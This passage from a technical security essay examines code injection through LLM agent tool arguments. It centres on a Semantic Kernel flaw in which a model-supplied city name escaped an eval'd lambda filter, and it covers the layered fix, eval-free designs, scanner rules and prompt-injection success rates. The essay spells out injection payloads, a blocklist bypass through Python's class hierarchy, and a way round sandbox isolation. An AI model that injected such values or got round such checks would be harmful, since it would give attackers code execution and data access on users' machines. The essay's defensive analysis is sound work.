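Another design, used in the interactive Python shell IPython, walks through the syntax tree and evaluates each permitted node itself instead of passing the checked text to `eval`. IPython's *Module* lists five policies for this evaluator, from `forbidden`, which evaluates nothing, to `dangerous`, which calls the ordinary `eval`. Under the three policies in between, the evaluator doesn't carry out imports, assignments, loops or definitions. Even so, the documentation says only that the evaluator is meant to prevent unwanted side effects, and gives no guarantee against malicious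 code.

### Running the code in a separate process

Running generated code in a separate process doesn't stop injected code from running, and by itself does little to limit what that code can reach. The new process normally runs as the same user, can open the same files, and inherits the environment variables, where many agents keep their API keys. To restrict it, the developer has to use a container, a virtual machine or the operating system's controls to withhold files, passwords and network access, and should also limit its running time and memory.

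This guard works only if whatever crosses the boundary is safe. That was not the case in Semantic Kernel, where the model could use a file download function to copy a script from an isolated environment into the Windows Startup folder. The attack needed no fault in the isolated environment, and Microsoft says that exposing the function effectively negated the isolation.

Injected code in an isolated process can still affect the main program through the process's reply. Even if the main program accepts only JSON, the reply can contain false results or a prompt injection. Injected code can also read or change the data that the process needs, such as the hotel records in a process that filters hotels, however strict the container is.

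### CVE-2026-26030: the quote in Semantic Kernel's hotel search

The Python version of Semantic Kernel combined a tree check with emptied built-ins, and Microsoft's own researchers got past both. Their May 2026 post describes how a single prompt could start a program on the machine running the agent, which they demonstrated by opening the Windows calculator.

The researchers built an agent for finding hotels. They put the hotel records in Semantic Kernel's In-Memory Vector Store, which keeps data in the program's own memory, and gave the model a `search_hotels` tool that took a city as an argument. For each search, a filter first selected the hotels in that city, and the store then ranked them by comparing embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text.

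The flaw was in the filter, which the framework built as Python source. In simplified form:

```python
new_filter = f"lambda x: x.{field} == '{value}'"
```

For a search in Paris, this produces the string `lambda x: x.city == 'Paris'`. It defines a lambda, a short function without a name, that takes a hotel record, `x`, and returns whether its city is Paris. The framework passed the string to `eval` to create the function, which it then used to filter the records.

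The model chose the value, and the framework didn't escape it. Suppose the city is `' or print("hello") or '`. The filter becomes:

```python
lambda x: x.city == '' or print("hello") or ''
```

The first quote in the value closes the string, and the last one pairs with the template's closing quote to make an empty string. Creating the function prints nothing. The injected `print` call runs when the store applies the filter, once for each hotel whose city isn't blank, because Python evaluates what follows an `or` only when the part before it is false.

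In Semantic Kernel, this harmless example would have failed because the framework had removed `print`. Its developers had expected attacks on the filter, and they checked the string in three ways:

1. The whole expression had to be a lambda, which ruled out import statements and class definitions.
2. No name or attribute in the syntax tree could be on a blocklist, which included `eval`, `exec`, `open` and `__import__`.
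3. `eval` ran with emptied built-ins.

The lambda requirement didn't stop the injection because a lambda's body continues to the end of the expression. Everything after the injected `or` became part of the developer's lambda, so the whole expression still met the requirement.

The blocklist omitted several attributes that the researchers used, including one that loads modules and one that runs shell commands. Emptying the built-ins didn't stop the attack either, because it began with a value that Python can create without them. It then went through Python's class hierarchy to reach a class that can import modules.

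Microsoft mentions another gap that the attack didn't need. The check looked at names and attributes but ignored square brackets, and the post gives `obj['__class__']` as another way to write `obj.__class__`. The two are equivalent in JavaScript, but in Python square brackets look up an item instead of an attribute. The gap was still real because some Python dictionaries hold functions under their names. An expression that reached such a dictionary could have looked up a blocked function by giving its name as a string, which the check would not have examined.

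The attacker needed a way to influence the model's input, and the agent's search tool had to use the in-memory store with its default settings. MITRE's *Microsoft Semantic Kernel InMemoryVectorStore filter functionality vulnerable to remote code execution* (2026), published on 19 February, rates the severity 10 out of 10 and lists every version before 1.39.4 as affected. The US cybersecurity agency CISA added an assessment the next day that lists no known exploitation.

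Upgrading doesn't show whether anyone exploited the flaw earlier. Microsoft advises developers to search logs from when a vulnerable version was installed, looking for signs such as command lines started by the agent's process or unusual outgoing connections. If they find any, they should treat the machine as compromised and replace every credential the agent could reach.

### The four layers of the fix

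Microsoft describes a fix with four layers, all of which examine the syntax tree. The table applies each one to the harmless `print` example.

| Layer | What it does | Effect on the example |
|---|---|---|
| Allowlist of node types | Permits constructs such as comparisons, boolean logic, arithmetic and literals | Accepts the comparison and both uses of `or` |
| Allowlist of functions | Permits calls only to functions considered safe | Rejects the call to `print` |
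| Blocklist of attributes | Rejects attributes that lead into the class hierarchy | Finds nothing to reject |
| Restriction on names | Permits only the lambda's own parameter, here `x` | Rejects the name `print` |

This is much stronger than the original check, because an attacker who finds an attribute missing from the blocklist still needs a function to call. Attributes are still checked against a blocklist because the allowlist of node types has to permit attribute access for filters to read fields such as `x.city`. Allowing only the fields in hotel records would be stricter, but it would also reject filters that call a method on a field.

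All four layers inspect the finished string, so they can't distinguish the parts that came from the model from the rest. A city name that adds only another permitted comparison would pass all of them.

### Did the fix also encode the city name?

The published records don't show whether version 1.39.4 changed how the framework inserts the city into the string. GitHub's *Microsoft Semantic Kernel InMemoryVectorStore filter functionality vulnerable to remote code execution* (2026) links to one code change and describes it as blocking dangerous attribute names in filter expressions. Miggo's *CVE-2026-26030* analyses that change and reports a new blocklist of attributes, but doesn't mention quoting or escaping.

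That is only one of Microsoft's four layers, so the others probably arrived in separate changes. NewReleases lists a change in version 1.39.2 that "inversed the filter logic" for in-memory stores. This could be the switch from a blocklist to an allowlist, but the change's title isn't enough to confirm it.

Semantic Kernel did start encoding the value at some point. The file that builds the filter, which Microsoft (2025) added to the repository in June 2025, contained a new helper function by April 2026. The helper, `_format_filter_literal`, returns `repr(value)`, and the template no longer has quotation marks around the gap. In simplified form, the line is now:

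```python
new_filter = f"lambda x: x.{field} == {value!r}"
```

With this line, the hostile city name stays inside its string and matches no hotels. The improvement may have come with version 1.41.0, for which NewReleases lists a "refinement" of the in-memory filter. The commit history from Microsoft (2026) dates that change to 12 March, three weeks after the advisory. Developers can confirm that they have the encoder by looking for `_format_filter_literal` in the installed package instead of relying on the version number.

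The new line still splices in the field name without checking it. Normally this is safe, because the name comes from the tool's parameter list, which the developer writes. It would become a flaw if an agent built that list from someone else's tool schema.

### A filter without eval

The hotel search doesn't need to generate code at all. An ordinary function can compare a field with a value:

```python
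FIELDS = {"city", "stars"}

def equals(field, value):
    if field not in FIELDS:
        raise ValueError(f"unknown field: {field!r}")
    return lambda hotel: getattr(hotel, field) == value

matches = equals("city", city)
results = [hotel for hotel in hotels if matches(hotel)]
```

The lambda here is part of the developer's source code and refers to `value` as a variable. Python never parses the city name as code, so there is no string literal to break out of, and the program needs neither an encoder nor a tree check. It still needs the list of fields, because `getattr` can read any attribute of a record, including ones unrelated to hotels.

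The same approach works for other comparisons. Each permitted comparison gets a name, and a dictionary connects the name to a function from Python's `operator` module:

```python
import operator

COMPARISONS = {"equals": operator.eq, "at least": operator.ge}

def compare(field, comparison, value):
    if field not in FIELDS or comparison not in COMPARISONS:
        raise ValueError("unknown field or comparison")
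    test = COMPARISONS[comparison]
    return lambda hotel: test(getattr(hotel, field), value)
```

A search for hotels with at least four stars uses `compare("stars", "at least", 4)`. The program can combine conditions by requiring all of them to be true. The developer has to add each new kind of comparison by hand. This is less convenient than accepting any Python expression, but it limits a search to what the developer has allowed.

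Semantic Kernel's interface already allows this design. Its search options accept a filter as either a string or a function, and Microsoft's code comments say that developers can replace the default function that builds filters. An earlier version of the framework also kept the field and value separate. Microsoft's *Semantic Kernel Python Gets a Major Vector Store Upgrade* (2025) contrasts that older style, `equal_to("category", "AI")`, with the lambda filters that replaced it in version 1.34. Lambdas are pleasant and safe for a developer to write by hand, but they became dangerous when the framework wrote them as text around a value chosen by a model.

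### Why these guards don't protect generated files

A check around `eval` doesn't cover code in a generated file, because an `import` statement runs that code. Moving the check to the import doesn't solve the problem, since a generated client needs most of what the check would forbid.

Running the code with empty built-ins would stop nearly every generated client from loading, because Python uses the built-in functions `__import__` to carry out import statements and `__build_class__` to create classes. An allowlist for the syntax tree would also have to permit function calls, because generated data models use them in decorators and default values. Some of the injected code in datamodel-code-generator ended up in those same places, and a check on the finished file can't easily tell a call in the template from one that an API description added.

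Files that contain only settings are an exception, since a program can read them without importing them:

```python
import ast

def read_settings(path):
    with open(path, encoding="utf-8") as file:
        tree = ast.parse(file.read())
    settings = {}
    for statement in tree.body:
        match statement:
            case ast.Assign(targets=[ast.Name(id=name)], value=value):
                settings[name] = ast.literal_eval(value)
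            case _:
                raise ValueError("only simple assignments are allowed")
    return settings
```

This function accepts `DESCRIPTION = "Finds hotels."` and returns the description in a dictionary. If a description breaks out of its string and adds `print("hello")` as a second statement, the function raises an error. It also rejects a call hidden inside the assigned expression, because `literal_eval` accepts only literal values. But any program that imports the same file still runs the injected code. For a new project, storing the settings as JSON is simpler.

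Process isolation works for generated clients because it doesn't depend on what the code looks like. A developer can import and test a new client in a container that holds no passwords. But the client eventually has to run in the real application, with the credentials for the web service it calls. Injected code in a method the tests never called would first run there.

### What the CodeQL and Semgrep rules look for

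Static analysis tools can find dangerous calls before a program runs, but their standard rules for code injection also concentrate on functions such as `eval`. CodeQL's *Code injection* describes a Python rule that reports the path from user input, such as a web request parameter, to code that evaluates it. In its example, a web application inserts a visitor's first name into a string of Python and passes the string to `exec`. The recommended version calls the intended function directly with the name as its argument, much as the hotel filter above does.

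Semgrep's rules match the calls themselves. According to Semgrep, the aim is to keep developers away from risky patterns, so that nobody has to work out whether each one is exploitable. Its Python rules cover `exec` and `eval` as well as less familiar ways of running text:

- `logging.config.listen`, which accepts logging settings over a network connection and evaluates parts of them
- the interactive interpreters in Python's `code` module
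- functions that run a string in a subinterpreter, a second interpreter inside the same process
- `typing.get_type_hints`, which evaluates annotations

If a program can't avoid `eval`, Semgrep suggests keeping outside text away from it or removing every character that isn't a letter or digit. Removing those characters would have stopped input from breaking out of its string in Semantic Kernel, but it would also have turned `New York` into `NewYork`, so the search would have found no hotels. Removing characters isn't enough when the expression has no quotation marks around the text, because a word made only of letters can be the name of a variable.

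Neither CodeQL's description of its rule nor Semgrep's list covers text that is saved to a file and run later. In the generator that saves an agent's description, the text ends up in `file.write(source)`, which looks the same as saving any other document. The program that loads the file runs `import agent_config`, which contains a fixed name and no outside text. A tool that traces values would have to identify the file written by one program as the module imported by the other, possibly in a different repository. A scan without warnings is therefore weak evidence that a code generator is safe.

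A project can partly fill this gap with a custom rule, which both tools accept. The rule can treat the function that saves generated source as the sink and require every outside value to pass through an encoder first. It has to distinguish between encoders, because a rule that accepts any escape function would have missed Orval's use of a string encoder inside a comment. CodeQL's rules also track text only from sources defined as untrusted, so a developer may have to add tool arguments and fields from API descriptions to those sources.

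## Why values and sinks both need guards

A program that evaluates generated code needs both an encoder at the argument layer and a check at the sink, because the two fail in different ways. The argument for this has three premises, all open to objection: an attacker may control any value that a model can influence, encoding protects only the places where a developer applies it, and a check on the finished code can't identify which parts the developer wrote.

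### Can a developer trust a model's output?

Microsoft tells developers to treat any tool parameter that a model can influence as attacker-controlled. A developer might reasonably ask why the city names a model supplies need encoding if the model almost never obeys hidden instructions. Models do resist prompt injection far better than they used to. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* makes the boldest version of this claim in its title, based on a test of 129 browser scenarios with ten attacks on each. According to Anthropic, which ran the test, no attack succeeded against its model Claude Opus 5 with the strongest safeguards switched on. Without them, attacks succeeded in 11 scenarios, compared with 81 for the previous model, Opus 4.8.

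Other tests from 2026 are less reassuring:

| Test | Attempts allowed | Model | Attacker's success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gray Swan benchmark | 15 | Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% |
| Gray Swan benchmark | 15 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% |
| Coding tasks, without extra safeguards | 200 per scenario | Claude Opus 5 | 13 of 40 scenarios |
| Search by a group of agents | 320 per scenario | Gemini 4 Argon | 34 of 100 scenarios |
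| Search by a group of agents | 320 per scenario | Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 99 of 100 scenarios each |

The first three rows are Anthropic's figures. In its coding test, only 0.56% of individual attempts succeeded, but over many attempts that was enough to break about a third of the scenarios. Anthropic points out that real attackers can rarely practise on their target system or try hundreds of times unnoticed.

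The Gray Swan benchmark grew out of a public competition run by the security company Gray Swan. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, report that 464 people made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models in an earlier round. Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates from 0.5% to 8.5%. The researchers treat these rates as an upper bound for attacks that get only one turn, because participants could see the conversation they were attacking.

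The last two rows, from *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026), are the closest to code injection. An attack counted as a success only if the model called an unrelated tool with the attacker's arguments, matching every number exactly and any text almost exactly. An attacker needs that kind of control to break out of a string. The researchers had switched off the defences outside the Gemini models. The tool calls were harmless, so a model's caution about obvious harm gave it little protection, and a city name with a stray quotation mark doesn't look very harmful either.

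The same paper shows how much a model's apparent resistance depends on the attacker. When weaker Gemini models searched for attacks, Gemini 4 Argon resisted every one for the first 150 attempts. When Argon itself ran the search, attacks succeeded in 13 of the 100 scenarios within the same limit. A good score against current attackers is therefore weak evidence that a model will resist next year's.

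Resistance also varies between models, and the developer of an agent framework doesn't choose which model its users connect. Microsoft illustrated its attack on Semantic Kernel with a model running locally. *INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models on long command-line tasks and found that 19.6% of attacks succeeded on average. Newer or more capable models were not consistently safer: 26.3% of attacks succeeded against GPT-5 and 8.4% against the smaller GPT-5-Nano. The scaffolding also affected whether attacks succeeded. When the researchers replayed 456 successful attacks in two commercial coding agents, only 102 still worked.

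Results from chat tests may not hold for tool calls. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports low failure rates when attacks arrived directly in chat and higher rates when they came through tools and outside content. *Red-Teaming Coding Agents from a Tool-Invocation Perspective* (Xie, Luo and colleagues, 2025) found that models are often less likely to refuse when filling in a tool's arguments than when chatting.

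Few people in the field claim that prompt injection is solved. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) welcomes the progress but calls prevention impossible in the general case. Anthropic described even a 1% attack success rate as a meaningful risk when it released Opus 4.5. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) says that several AI companies are paying for a public contest to attack agent products this way, which suggests that they don't consider the problem solved either.

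Code templates would still need to encode values even if the model resisted every attack, because API descriptions and saved settings reach templates without passing through a model. Harmless values need encoding too. A template that puts single quotes around a city name fails on L'Aquila because the apostrophe ends the string early.

### Encoding protects only the places that use it

Python's `repr` correctly escapes every ordinary string, but only if the generator calls it. A generator may insert values in dozens of places, and an attacker needs only one where the developer forgot to call `repr`. The long run of single-field fixes in datamodel-code-generator shows how easily developers miss one.

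New generators should pass every value through a typed template, as in Ajv, so that developers don't have to remember to encode it themselves. A second guard is still needed because the template must have a way to insert real code, such as a type or an import path, and a developer can send untrusted text that way by mistake. A colleague can also bypass the template by writing a plain f-string in a new file, which will pass every test that uses ordinary strings such as city names.

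Security engineers call the underlying principle complete mediation, which means checking every access and not just the first. It goes back to a 1975 paper by Saltzer and Schroeder. *LLM Agents Should Employ Security Principles* (Zhang, Su and colleagues, 2025) applies it to agents along with defence in depth, or several layers of protection. The paper recommends layers partly because no current defence for language models comes with a formal guarantee. That reason doesn't quite fit encoders, which can be exactly right for a given context. But nobody can guarantee that a large program calls the right encoder everywhere, so a second guard is useful even when the first has no bugs.

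### A check on finished code can't tell who wrote it

A check at the sink covers every gap at once, because all the text passes through it. It might therefore seem to make encoding redundant, provided that it uses a strict allowlist. The function below is an illustration, not the code of any product, and it is stricter than many real checks:

```python
import ast

PERMITTED = (
    ast.Expression, ast.BoolOp, ast.And, ast.Or, ast.Compare, ast.Eq,
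    ast.GtE, ast.Constant, ast.Attribute, ast.Name, ast.Load,
)

def run_filter(text, hotels):
    tree = ast.parse(text, mode="eval")
    for node in ast.walk(tree):
        if not isinstance(node, PERMITTED):
            raise ValueError(f"not permitted: {type(node).__name__}")
        if isinstance(node, ast.Name) and node.id != "hotel":
            raise ValueError(f"unknown name: {node.id}")
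        if isinstance(node, ast.Attribute) and node.attr not in {"city", "stars"}:
            raise ValueError(f"unknown field: {node.attr}")
    code = compile(tree, "<filter>", "eval")
    return [h for h in hotels if eval(code, {"__builtins__": {}, "hotel": h})]
```

A filter can compare two fields of a hotel with fixed values and combine the comparisons with `and` and `or`. It can't call a function or use any name except `hotel`. Suppose the program builds the filter without encoding the city:

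```python
text = f"hotel.city == '{city}'"
```

Three values of `city` give these results:

| `city` | Finished filter | Check | Hotels returned |
|---|---|---|---|
| `Paris` | `hotel.city == 'Paris'` | Accepts it | Those in Paris |
| `' or print("hello") or '` | `hotel.city == '' or print("hello") or ''` | Rejects the function call | None |
| `Paris' or True or '` | `hotel.city == 'Paris' or True or ''` | Accepts it | All of them |

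In the last row, the value closes its string and adds `or True`, which makes the condition true for every hotel. The filter still contains only a comparison, boolean logic and literals, all of which the check has to permit. No program starts and no error appears. This is only a nuisance with hotels, but if a similar filter restricted customers to their own bookings, the same trick would expose every customer's bookings.

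A developer might respond by forbidding `True` next to `or`. That blocks this value, but no rule about the finished text can work in general. Suppose the application also offers a search in two cities:

```python
one_city = f"hotel.city == '{city}'"
two_cities = f"hotel.city == '{first}' or hotel.city == '{second}'"
```

With `Paris` and `Rome`, the second template produces this filter:

```python
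hotel.city == 'Paris' or hotel.city == 'Rome'
```

If `city` is `Paris' or hotel.city == 'Rome`, the first template produces an injected filter with exactly the same characters as one the developer intended. A check that receives only the text can't distinguish the two, so it either blocks a legitimate search or lets the injection through.

A check could tell these two filters apart if it were given more than the text. SQLCheck, Su and Wassermann's tool for database queries, relies on marks that show where each input starts and ends. But the program has to mark every value before joining it to the template, and a developer who forgets to encode a value could just as easily forget to mark it.

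Encoding the value solves the problem directly:

```python
text = f"hotel.city == {city!r}"
```

The hostile city name now produces a single comparison with an odd string, and no hotel matches it:

```python
hotel.city == "Paris' or True or '"
```

### When the encoder is missing or no use

The check is still worth having, because it limits the damage when a developer forgets a field. Suppose the search also accepts a minimum number of stars. The tool's schema says that `stars` is a number, so the developer encodes only the city, and nothing in the scaffolding enforces the schema:

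```python
text = f"hotel.city == {city!r} and hotel.stars >= {stars}"
```

If `stars` is `print("hello")`, the encoder on `city` does nothing, but `run_filter` rejects the call, as it would a call that deleted files. If `stars` is `0 or True`, the filter passes the check and returns every hotel. The check doesn't fix the flaw, but it greatly reduces the harm, from possibly running any program to returning the wrong records.

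Encoding can't protect a tool that is supposed to accept an expression. A travel agent's software might let the model write the whole filter, such as `hotel.stars >= 4 and hotel.city == 'Rome'`. Encoding the filter with `repr` would turn it into a string, and Python treats any non-empty string as true, so the search would return every hotel. As with the calculator, the protection has to come from the allowlist.

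Whoever controls this filter can also send `True`, so the filter mustn't decide which records a user may see. The program should first select those records in ordinary code and pass only them to `run_filter`. This is also sensible for searches with an encoded city, because a mistake in the filter then can't expose records the user isn't allowed to read.

### Scanning for suspicious words is not encoding

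Some programs guard tool arguments by searching them for words such as `import`, `exec` or `eval`. This is easy to confuse with encoding because it happens at the argument layer, but it is a blocklist. It misses the injection `Paris' or True or '`, which contains none of those words. A simple search also rejects a hotel description that mentions "important" information or "executive" suites, and adding `or` to the list would block "New York". An encoder avoids both kinds of error because it turns any text into a string literal instead of deciding which text to reject.

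Scanners that use a language model to look for harmful text are more flexible than word lists, but they can also be wrong. Nguyen and colleagues tested two of them, Llama Guard and Qwen Guard, on attacks that succeeded 58.2% of the time without a defence. About 44% still succeeded with either scanner, while explicit warnings in the prompt cut the rate to 14.3%. Such measures are useful against prompt injection, but a code template has an exact encoder, so there is little reason to rely on a fallible check there.

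### Which guard stops which attack

The table applies if the encoder is correct wherever the developer uses it and the allowlist is like the one in `run_filter`. The last column covers generated files that programs only import, so there is no `eval` call where a check could run.

| Attack | Encoder | Allowlist at `eval` | File that is only imported |
|---|---|---|---|
| A value closes its string and adds a function call | Stops it | Stops it | The encoder stops it |
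| A value closes its string and adds `or True` | Stops it | Lets it through | The encoder stops it |
| A field nobody encoded contains a function call | Doesn't apply | Stops it | Nothing stops it |
| A field nobody encoded contains `0 or True` | Doesn't apply | Lets it through | Nothing stops it |
| A field meant for code contains a harmful function call | Can't be used | Stops it | An allowlist in the generator can stop it |
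| A harmful file path stays inside its string | Lets it through | Lets it through | The program has to check the path |

Generated files depend most heavily on the encoder, because one unescaped field can lead directly to code execution. They need a different kind of check as their second guard, such as a test that compares syntax trees before anyone uses the file, or a container in which the file is first imported.

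### Objections to using both

Removing the sink is better than guarding it, as in the hotel search built from ordinary comparison functions. Where removal is possible, a developer should do that instead of adding guards. It isn't possible for a client library, which has to be code, and it is a lot of work for a tool whose users need to write their own expressions.

Two guards can also miss the same attack, especially if one team writes both. Developers who believe that `stars` is always a number will leave it unencoded, and may also decide that the check can skip whatever follows `>=`. A developer who doesn't know that a bare carriage return ends a Python comment will leave that character out of both the encoder and the tests.

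Anthropic argues that its layers are independent because one inspects text entering the model and the other inspects outgoing actions, so an attack has to defeat both. The browser results fit that argument, but placing two guards at different points doesn't ensure that they fail on different attacks. An encoder and an allowlist are more plausibly independent because they work from different information: the encoder uses the boundaries of each value, and the allowlist uses the set of operations a filter may perform. It still helps if somebody other than the author chooses the hostile test values.

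The strongest objection to using two guards seems to be that developers may rely on the second and leave the first one weak. Semantic Kernel's developers foresaw that a filter might contain harmful code and wrote a check for it, yet they left the city name unescaped. Nobody has published their reasons, but they could easily have assumed that the check solved the problem.

Testing each guard with the other switched off makes this less likely. The encoder has to keep `Paris' or True or '` inside its string without help from the check, and the check has to reject a function call in unencoded input. If a search uses fixed templates that contain only permitted syntax, and every value is encoded, the check should never reject a filter, so a rejection probably means that somebody missed a field. The developer should find and encode that field even though the check stopped the attack.
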